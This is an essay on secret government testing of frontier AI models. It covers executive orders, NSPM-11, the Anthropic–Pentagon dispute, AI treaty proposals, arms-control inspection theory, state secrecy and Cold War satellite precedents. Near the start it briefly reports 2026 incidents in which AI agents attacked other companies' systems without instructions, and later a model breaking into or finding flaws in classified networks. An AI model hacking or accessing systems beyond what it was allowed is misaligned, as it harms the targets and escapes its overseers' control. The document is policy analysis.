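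The companies made all the specific promises. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories were probably thinking of the incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI agents attacked other companies without instructions. The promise about hacking deals with loss of control and does not cover a customer's deliberate use of a model for attack. If Cyber Command told a model to break into a foreign network, the hacking would be intended and would not break the promise.

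Trump's signature on the accord adds no stated duty for the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the companies' terms as pressing ahead and policing themselves. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. If Congress did so, the law would regulate companies and leave the intelligence agencies no more restricted than before.

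### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 side by side

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's early access to models subject to "use" requirements that it does not specify. Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the security agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay". A developer who read both might well have wondered whether intelligence analysts would end up using a model handed over for a safety test.

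The order's stated purpose does not by itself prevent this. Trump put the protective aims in the opening section, where a president explains his policy, and set out no penalty or procedure for an agency that departs from them. The same section refers to deploying the best technology "to confront any and all threats to our country", which a lawyer at Cyber Command could cite in good faith. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the defensive measures in isolation, but thinks the order deserves more criticism than it has received.

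The most concrete protective measure in the order is a clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump told the Treasury to set it up with companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, after consulting the NSA and others. It is meant to find and confirm flaws and to coordinate "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", according to the Federal Register. But the clearinghouse is in section 2 of the order and the classified benchmark in section 3, and no clause requires the testers to pass on the flaws that a model finds during a test.

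NSPM-11 does not plainly tell officials to take over test copies. Its instructions on rapid access are mostly about buying. Agencies are to revise their procurement rules to close the gap "between what is available to the public and to our national security workforce". An unreleased model isn't available to the public, so it isn't part of that gap. On the most natural reading, Trump wanted spies and soldiers to have the best commercial models as soon as they were released.

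Other parts of the memorandum are less reassuring. Trump told the intelligence, defence and energy chiefs and the director of the NSA to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" that staff on different secure networks can use. Such exchanges would naturally hold models that agencies have bought or built, but the wording doesn't exclude models that the government obtained for testing. Trump also asked the NSA and others for standard methods of testing AI for national security work, "at appropriate classification levels". The NSA therefore helps judge both whether a model is dangerous and whether it is useful. A high score for hacking is evidence of both, so an official who sees it while assessing the danger also learns that the model could be useful.

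The test's protective purpose does not by itself restrict later use. The "use" requirements are most likely to restrict it, since operational use would break an agreement that allowed only testing. It is not publicly known whether any such agreement exists.

### What NSPM-11 kept and dropped

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed in October 2024, together with its "associated guidance". NSM-25 did not promise peaceful use. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, gives part of the memorandum's title as "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives". Biden also wanted classified testing, and told the NSA to develop tests of whether models, "if misused, could accelerate offensive cyber operations". The words "if misused" tied the tests to a threat, whereas the 2026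 order uses the broader phrase "advanced cyber capabilities".

NSM-25 had a public framework that limited the security agencies' use of AI. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited some uses, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but not offensive hacking.

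NSPM-11 replaces that list with a single sentence, which bars the agencies from developing or using AI "to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized ...". The last item adds little, since the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the rights of "American citizens", although the Constitution protects many people in the United States who are not citizens.

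The White House gives a different account in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which describes NSM-25 as outdated, burdened with "ideological mandates", and likely to leave the armed forces dependent on a single supplier. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees Trump's memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on a technology that the government did not design and cannot replicate (*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from a research centre at Fudan University in China, cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who finds a good deal of continuity with Biden's policy in the way the memorandum makes commanders answerable for what their AI does.

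EPIC's criticism also needs qualifying, because Trump asked for a new policy on AI in national security systems that could restore some of what he dropped. The policy was due within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and he said that it should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". He also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable, so outsiders can't compare all of the new rules with the old ones. The Fudan analysis complains that nobody has specified whether Congress, the courts or the president decides where the limits lie, and concludes that the limits are "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". The complaint is fair, even though it comes from a rival power.

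### Company terms as a second source of limits

A company can limit what a government does with its model through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Neither limit is very durable if the company wants the business. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later.

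MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to supply the military, and soldiers could have used Claude for much ordinary war work within both limits, so the limits did not restrict Claude to peaceful use.

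When the talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. The label lets the department bar a company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she objected to the wider campaign, in which the government ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

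On 25 September a federal appeals court panel in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding a separate designation of the company under a 2018 law on supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but in its view the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

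The Pentagon has a reasonable point about software used in the field. A commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will refuse to do, and the tool is less reliable if its supplier can change that overnight. This would justify buying from another supplier. It is harder to see why it justifies using a legal power that Congress created to keep dangerous products out of government systems, when Anthropic had stated its two limits openly.

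Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, made a similar argument to the court on 20 October. They called the process a sham because Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he formally made it. They also warned that no company could keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might earn it the same label. According to MeriTalk, they also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, even though the department regards the model's maker as a risk.

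Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but under Lin's ruling it may not extend the punishment to the rest of Anthropic's business.

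Trump's NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which their staff depend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That slightly overstates the order, which applies only to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The memorandum also allows waivers of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore drop a company as a supplier because of its limits on use but continue testing its models.

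Such a company would be in a weak position in those tests. Anthropic trains its model to follow the restriction that worried Katsas, but a version with reduced safeguards might not refuse a tester's request to help with mass surveillance. The written agreement about use would then be the only limit left, and to enforce it, the company would have to find out that somebody had broken it.

### Proposals for a treaty on peaceful AI

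Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Five states keep their weapons. Several writers have proposed something similar for AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), whose name recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and keep the technology away from states that refuse to join.

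Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would check that each country properly regulates frontier developers on its territory. Under a second agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because chips are scarce and few companies make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled dual-use good in the nuclear trade has between six and 59 manufacturers. He admits that his case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power.

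Under this plan for safe, supervised development, a country would have to regulate AI well to get chips, but it would not have to renounce military AI. Belfield does hope for a "peaceful regime", and he counts peacefulness among the advantages of a further proposal, a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. But that project would operate behind extensive security controls, so everyone outside the alliance would have to trust that it was peaceful.

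In domestic regulation, the secret work that most concerns Belfield is a company training a powerful model without its government's knowledge. One method he describes is to send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The method protects trade secrets, because the auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing, and it might well catch a dishonest company. It would be of little use against a government that reported a training run but lied about its purpose, because the chips would behave the same way whether the model was learning to design medicines or to hack into power stations.

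Nuclear inspectors can learn something about a country's intentions by measuring how enriched its uranium is, because most power stations use uranium enriched to a few per cent and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. No comparable measurement would distinguish a peaceful AI model from a military one, since a hospital and Cyber Command can use the same weights. A treaty that allowed only peaceful AI would therefore have to govern how governments use their models after training, and most of the evidence of that use is classified.

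The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs because they had tested one before 1967. An AI treaty closely modelled on it would presumably exempt states including the United States and China, so it might leave their secret programmes alone and restrict everybody else's. If the negotiators exempted no one, they would have to decide whether the NSA's benchmark was a peaceful activity. On the strict reading it would not be, and the United States would have to take the tests away from the military or stay out of the treaty.

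## When a secret test breaks a public promise

A secret test breaks a promise to publish, but it breaks a promise of peaceful use only if someone later uses the results for a non-peaceful purpose. Outsiders seldom see how the results are used, so they can ask for an inspection or guess at the government's purpose from its secrecy.

### The Mythos exercise

In 2026 Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model on highly sensitive US government computer systems. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press in June that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. The testing was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme with technology companies to secure critical software.

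Senator Mark Warner had already mentioned the exercise at a Senate hearing on 11 June, in much stronger terms. "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems," he said, adding that it took hours rather than weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

The two accounts agree on a timescale of hours but differ on what Mythos did. Warner described it breaking in, while the official described only finding vulnerabilities, and a well-run network has further defenses behind the first. The official also gave no proportion to compare with Warner's "almost all". Warner spoke on the record but was relaying what someone else had told him, while the official would not be named, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's account is safer to use because it claims less and Warner's account implies most of it. Warner may still be right, since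 the official did not deny that Mythos eventually got in.

Even on the narrower account, the agencies learned things that would help an attacker as well as a defender. They found flaws to repair, and any flaw in commercial software is also present in every foreign ministry that runs the software, until it installs the repair. (Knowing about a mistake in how one American network was set up helps only that network's defenders and anyone who attacks it.) The agencies also learned how fast Mythos works, so a defender knows how quickly to patch and a commander knows roughly how long an attack would take to prepare. Their staff also got practice using the model and learned which instructions and tools get the best results. This experience is the easiest to reuse, because it does not depend on who owns the network. It could have helped with the NSA's reported work on rival countries' networks, though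 nothing public shows that it did.

How an agency handles the flaws after a test is better evidence of its purpose than the test itself. If it blocked a flaw on American networks without telling the manufacturer, everyone else would remain exposed, but the test would still look to outsiders like a successful defensive one.

### How much an inspector can safely see

If an allied government asked for proof that the exercise was defensive, its inspectors would want to know which systems the testers examined, which flaws they found and what they did about each one. That information would reveal the weak points of the most sensitive American networks.

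Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set it out in a model with two states. State A wants to be sure that state B is not secretly building weapons. Both would be better off with an agreement, since neither would then have to pay for an arms race. Let *t* be the probability that A notices if B cheats in a given period. A closer inspection raises *t*. The agreement can hold only if

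*t* ≥ *t*_min (the inspection is close enough to deter B from cheating), and

*t* ≤ *t*_max (the inspection does not show A so much that A would rather exploit it than keep the agreement).

If *t*_min is greater than *t*_max, no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, so the two sides cannot reach an agreement even though both would prefer one.

The lower limit comes from B's temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, B will comply if

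[*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that B's secret effort produces a weapon in one period, *G* is what B would gain from the weapon compared with being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *R* is the reward for compliance that B would lose. The left side contains *p* as well as *t* because A finds out in any case once the weapon exists. With the invented values *p* = 0.1, *R* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, B complies if *t* is at least 0.44. For a more valuable weapon, with *G* = 90, *t* must be at least 0.78. If A would start to exploit what its inspectors see once *t* passed 0.6, the two states can agree about the first weapon but not about the second.

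The upper limit depends on what else is near the thing A inspects. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger an inspection would pose to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

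Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how weak they were. A minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The same powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In the 1980s, the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anytime, anywhere, then decided it could not accept such inspections in its own factories. The two sides reached a treaty only after they found a narrower inspection procedure.

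Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures to control arms, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and other causes also contributed. Their account of Iraq also assumes that inspectors with unlimited access could have established whether Iraq was still pursuing weapons. Other scholars doubt that any inspection could prove it had stopped. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that American investigators did something close to this after the invasion.

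That answer is less convincing for AI tests, because even full access to a test does not show what officials will do with the results. A government with nothing else to hide might still be unable to raise *t* to *t*_min.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapon technologies on two measures to find out which are hardest to control by agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap each additional unit is. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they are more likely to come across other secrets when integration is high.

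| | Military use easy to tell from civilian | Military use hard to tell from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of check | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships: agreements that states checked through their own intelligence | Cyber weapons: states considered limits but agreed none |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone". AI is not one of their 24 technologies, but they predict it will end up there, and there are good reasons to agree. Civilian and military users can run the same weights. The military copy may sit on a classified network, but outsiders cannot see that difference. Conversion is also fast, because staff can switch a model from repairing software to attacking it by changing its instructions.

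US policy is pushing AI towards a high level of integration, since Trump wants the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Businesses use the same models for work ranging from customer service to drug research, and adding a user costs little once a company has trained the model. An inspector who examined how an army used its main model might therefore learn about its logistics, intelligence and planning at once.

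A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. By the early 1970s they were putting their missiles in silos and launching their civilian rockets from well-known centres, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Civilian and military uses of space technology, however, became harder to tell apart, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. AI that finds software flaws is in much the same position, because the flaws it finds can be fixed or exploited.

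The pattern is only suggestive, because Vaynman and Volpe made both the predictions and the ratings, and only five of their cases fall in the dead zone. They count motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but their summary mentions no attempt to limit these vehicles, so there may be no treaty simply because nobody wanted one.

An inspector would also not need to see every use of the model, only the test, and some tests are easy to isolate. A hacking test on a practice network reveals no weaknesses in real systems, so showing it to an ally would not help anyone break into an American system, though it would expose the questions and scores. The Mythos exercise involved real systems, where almost everything an inspector might look at was worth hiding. A government that wanted outsiders to believe its promises could let them see its tests on practice networks and keep the others closed,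 but tests on real systems are the most useful for defence.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. For AI, a government could promise to report flaws to manufacturers within a fixed time, and outsiders could check whether the repairs appeared. Vaynman and Volpe admit that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

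### What an observer can infer from secrecy

An observer who cannot inspect a test may still learn something from the news that it took place, or from a refusal to let anyone check it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much. The figures in the following example are invented.

An observer is 80% confident that a state keeps its promise to use AI peacefully. She thinks that states which keep the promise test models in secret 90% of the time, because they also need to know what an attacker could do. States that break it always test in secret. When she learns of a secret test, her new confidence is the probability of a promise-keeper that tests in secret, divided by the probability of any state that does so:

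(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.72 / 0.92 ≈ 0.78

Her confidence falls from 80% to about 78%. The test is hardly evidence at all, because she expected it from both kinds of state.

Suppose instead that she proposes a cheap check, one that would expose almost nothing secret. She thinks that promise-keepers would refuse it 30% of the time, perhaps out of habit or pride, and promise-breakers 90% of the time. The state refuses:

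(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57

This lowers her estimate from 80% to about 57%. If she learned of both the test and the refusal, and neither affected the likelihood of the other, it would fall to about 55%.

The result is different if the check is intrusive and would reveal flaws in the state's own networks, so that states that keep their promises refuse it 80% of the time. A refusal then lowers her confidence that the state is keeping its promise only from 80% to about 78%.

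| What the observer learns | How likely if the state keeps its promise | How likely if it breaks its promise | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests in secret | 90% | 100% | 78% |
| It refuses a cheap check | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| It accepts a cheap check | 70% | 10% | 97% |
| It refuses an intrusive check | 80% | 90% | 78% |

American officials made roughly this mistake over Iraq. They treated a refusal of intrusive inspections like a refusal of inspections that an honest government could easily accept. An observer should therefore ask how much a check would harm an honest government before drawing any conclusion from a refusal. Governments that want to be trusted have a reason to look for checks that reveal little, since accepting one raises the observer's confidence to 97%.

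Nobody has measured the real rates, and a rival government would probably start well below 80%. The example also assumes the looser reading of "peaceful", under which a state can test in secret without breaking its promise. If the state has promised to make no military use of AI, and the observer learns that a military agency ran the test, she can conclude without Bayes' rule that the state broke its promise.

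### What a government owes its citizens

Other governments want to know whether a secret test threatens them. Citizens have a further claim to know about the test, because their government runs it on their behalf and with their taxes. They may object to the secrecy even if the test is entirely defensive.

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in 1795. He argued that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as "hypothetical publicity", since officials only have to ask what would happen if they published the principle, without actually publishing it.

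An agency passes Kant's test if its principle is to test AI models in secret so that it can repair flaws before an enemy finds them, because it could announce this principle and carry on as before. The American government has more or less announced it. An agency fails Kant's test if its principle is to promise that its tests are defensive but use the results for attack whenever that is convenient. If it announced this, nobody would believe the promise and few companies would want to hand over their models.

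As Kant himself pointed out, a state strong enough to ignore objections can announce an unjust policy and pursue it anyway, so passing the test does not make a policy right. The result also depends on how one describes the action. A state can announce that it looks for flaws in foreign networks and still do so, but announcing "we will enter this ministry's mail server on Tuesday" would defeat the plan. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom the Encyclopedia contrasts with Kant, thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and many intelligence officers would presumably agree.

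Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, asks for actual publicity about the decision to keep a policy secret. A democracy needs some secret policies, and although citizens cannot judge the policies themselves, they can judge the decision to keep them secret if officials make and defend it in the open. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes his condition as "second order publicity about first order secrecy", alongside a requirement that the secrecy be necessary.

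The classified benchmark meets part of this condition. Trump ordered it in a published document, so anyone can argue about whether it should be classified. But the public doesn't know whether there are any rules on what agencies may do with the results.

Thompson's critics doubt that his two requirements, necessity and second-order publicity, justify as much as he thinks. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* points out that they are not the reasons he gives for openness in the first place. It suggests that he tacitly relies on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to the secrecy if asked. That is a weak basis for secret AI tests, since people's agreement probably depends on what happens to the results, which they don't know. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* starts from the nature of authority. A democratic government's decisions are supposed to bind citizens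 because of who made them, whatever their content. Citizens may therefore not need to know what was decided, but they do need to know that there was a decision and that the right people made it, which brings back much of what Thompson wanted.

An essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2026) criticizes the appeal to necessity. If a government may break its rule of openness when a threat is serious enough, officials have to decide what counts as serious enough whenever a new kind of threat appears. They may set the bar lower each time, until little is left of the rule. AI is a new threat of this kind, and the White House has already gone from classifying test questions to withholding an unclassified framework. But one example does not establish a trend, and a legislature could keep the bar from falling by making each exception expire unless it votes to renew it.

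### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) argues that whether people know a government is hiding something matters more than how much it hides. He builds on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who distinguished shallow from deep secrets in private dealings. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her but not what was said, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can demand an explanation. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep secret, and it would not occur to her to ask.

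Citizens also have trouble challenging something they don't know exists. Protect Democracy could sue over the White House framework because its existence was public knowledge. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people cannot easily use the Freedom of Information Act to request government records on something they have never heard of.

Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, because government secrets are rarely known to only one person. He measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. What sorts of people know is perhaps the most useful measure. If only the CIA's leaders and a few people in the White House know of a plan to kill a foreign prime minister, all of them work in a culture of secrecy and may share the same aims. If they have to tell several lawyers at the Justice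 Department, someone is likely to object that assassination is illegal. The secret is then shallower, even though the public still knows nothing.

By these measures the classified benchmark is a fairly shallow secret. Its existence is public, several departments work on it, and the companies know about it. The Mythos exercise was a deeper secret until Warner spoke on 11 June, but not a completely deep one, because the press had already reported that the NSA had the model. If an agency had used test results to plan an attack without telling anyone outside, that would be a deeper secret still.

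Pozen admits that hardly any secret is deep if it is described broadly enough, a difficulty he cannot fully solve. Everyone knows that the NSA breaks into foreign networks, so an official could claim that nobody should be surprised if the agency used a safety test to do so. That would be unfair to a company that had handed over its model only for testing. Pozen tries to deal with such cases by asking what people had notice of and could reasonably expect. A public promise makes this easier to judge, because people then know what to expect. A government that has promised to use test results only for defence cannot say that its citizens should have guessed otherwise.

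### Whether admitting the secret reveals too much

Thompson and Pozen both hold that a secret is easier to defend if its existence and its rules are public, and Kant's test points loosely in the same direction. The Bayesian example supports them. If a state has announced that it tests models in secret, an observer who hears of another test learns nothing new, and her confidence stays at 80%. Suppose that the state instead hid the fact that it was testing at all, and that she thinks promise-keepers do this 20% of the time and promise-breakers 60%. When she finds out, her confidence drops to 57%, as it did after the refusal of a cheap check. (These figures are invented too.)

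An intelligence official could reply, drawing largely on Pozen, that disclosing even the existence of a test gives something away. The more people know that there is a secret, the more of them will try to work out what it is. If the president announced that he would remove a certain prime minister "by any means necessary", thousands of people could pool what they knew and might well discover the assassination plot. Whatever a government tells its citizens about its testing also reaches its adversaries. In one sentence, Warner revealed to foreign intelligence services that an AI model could quickly find ways into American classified systems. A published rule can also help an enemy. If an agency said that it reported every flaw within 90 days, a foreign service would know how long an unreported one was likely to last.

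In some cases the official would be right. If the NSA were testing a copy of a foreign laboratory's unreleased model, admitting that the test existed would reveal that the agency had obtained the model. Most cases are less clear-cut. Warner's remark probably did some harm, but more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. A foreign service with a comparable model could learn much the same thing by testing that model. Warner's remark also warned American defenders, who would otherwise have had less reason to hurry.

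The objection is weakest against publishing the rules on use. An agency could say whether its testers may pass results to people who plan attacks, and who has to approve it, without identifying any flaw or system. If they may, the agency could lose the cooperation of some developers and the trust of some allies by publishing the rule. Those losses would matter, but they would arise because people objected to the rule, and under Kant's test, a rule that has to stay secret for that reason is unjust.

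## Spy satellites under a policy of peaceful space

In the 1950s the United States declared that it would use space peacefully while preparing to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. It reconciled the two by interpreting "peaceful" as non-aggressive rather than non-military. Other governments might never have accepted this interpretation if the Soviet Union had not also come to want spy satellites.

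### A scientific satellite as a precedent

An aircraft needs permission to cross another country's airspace. In 1955 nobody knew whether a satellite would need it too, because none existed. Richard Bissell, a CIA official, first had the idea that orbit should be open to any country that could reach it, according to The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy*. In February 1955 a panel of scientists advising President Eisenhower on surprise attack took up the idea and recommended a very small satellite and a re-examination of the law on "freedom of space".

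In NSC 5520, a secret policy paper dated 20 May 1955, Eisenhower's officials proposed launching a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. (The declassified copy comes with a later memorandum, the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957).) The satellite would gather data on the upper atmosphere and the shape of the earth, and it would also test the principle of freedom of space. If a harmless satellite crossed many countries without complaint, those countries would find it harder to object later to one with a camera.

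The officials wanted international sponsorship for the satellite "to emphasize its peaceful purposes", provided that the sponsors did not learn how the rocket worked or limit what else the United States did in space. They required that no one ask a country's consent before the satellite passed over it, since asking would have implied a right to refuse. The officials added that a satellite was not an offensive threat, because a bomb released from one would stay beside it in orbit. They also connected the project with "intelligence purposes", a phrase that the government kept out of the published text until the 1990s.

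The scientists who had asked for the satellite intended other countries to be free to inspect it and track it in flight, though they accepted that the rocket and its fuel would raise security problems, according to the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955). The policy paper partly met this aim by making the satellite and much of the information about its orbit public while keeping the means of launching classified.

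*Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955), which Eisenhower's press secretary issued in July, presented the project as the American contribution to the Year, with data for scientists of all nations. That was true, but it left out another of the government's reasons, which was to establish the right to fly over other countries. Historians still disagree about how much this counted in the decision. The Space Review recounts that the CIA cared enough about the project to put several million dollars into it when it ran over budget. Prestige certainly mattered too, and Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, called the project "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

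The United States lost the race to launch the first satellite, partly because it wanted its program to look peaceful. Military rockets would have been ready sooner, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, but the administration waited for a modified research rocket. It also chose an orbit that did not cross the Soviet Union. A launch from Florida would take the satellite no further north than 35 degrees, just short of the Soviet border. The American satellite would therefore have tested the principle of free overflight only on countries less likely to object.

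Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, was a better test. Six days later Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council (1957) that the Soviets had "proved very helpful". Their satellite had crossed practically every country on earth, and nobody had protested. The Soviet Union could now hardly claim that a satellite needed permission to pass overhead, though it could still object to what the satellite did while passing.

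### Corona and its cover name

In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a satellite that the CIA and the Air Force would build to photograph the Soviet Union. A month later he introduced the Science Advisory Committee's *Introduction to Outer Space* to the public with a few sentences on the duty to promote "the peaceful use of space". He had also received a report on a larger Air Force project, Weapons System 117L. His defence secretary, McElroy, wrote in *Letter from McElroy to Eisenhower* that studies since 1946 had found a "Satellite Intelligence System" feasible.

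Congress treated peaceful and military work in space as compatible. In the law that created NASA in July 1958, it declared that activities in space "should be devoted to peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind". The next subsection made the Defense Department responsible for weapons systems and military operations there.

A Corona satellite took pictures on film and sent the film back in a capsule, which parachuted towards the Pacific while an aircraft tried to catch it in the air. The Air Force could not hide the launches or the falling capsules, so it gave the satellites the public name Discoverer and said that it was testing equipment and studying how living things fared in space. To support the story, it put four mice on Discoverer 3, which failed to reach orbit. After a long run of failures, Discoverer 14 returned the first film in August 1960. That film covered more Soviet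 territory than all the spy plane flights of the previous four years.

The government's description of Discoverer was false, whereas the scientific satellite of 1955 had been what the government said it was. The Air Force was lucky that nobody disproved the description. In April 1959 the capsule from Discoverer 2, which carried no film, came down near Spitsbergen. There were Soviet miners there, and the Americans never found the capsule.

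### The U-2 and the weather story

The CIA had begun U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The plane flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The cover story was that NASA's predecessor, a civilian research body, was using U-2s to study high-altitude weather. This deceived mainly the American public and U.S. allies. The Soviet Union was never fooled, since it tracked the flights on radar and protested in diplomatic notes.

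On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the country. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead. NASA announced that a weather plane based in Turkey was missing and that its pilot had reported oxygen trouble. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down an American plane but did not mention the pilot. NASA added detail to its story and showed reporters a U-2 freshly painted with NASA markings. A State Department spokesman said on 6 May that there had been no deliberate attempt to violate Soviet airspace and never had been.

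The next day Khrushchev revealed that he had Powers alive, along with the camera and the film. The State Department then admitted that the plane had probably been gathering intelligence, but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight. This claim was also false, and on 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight.

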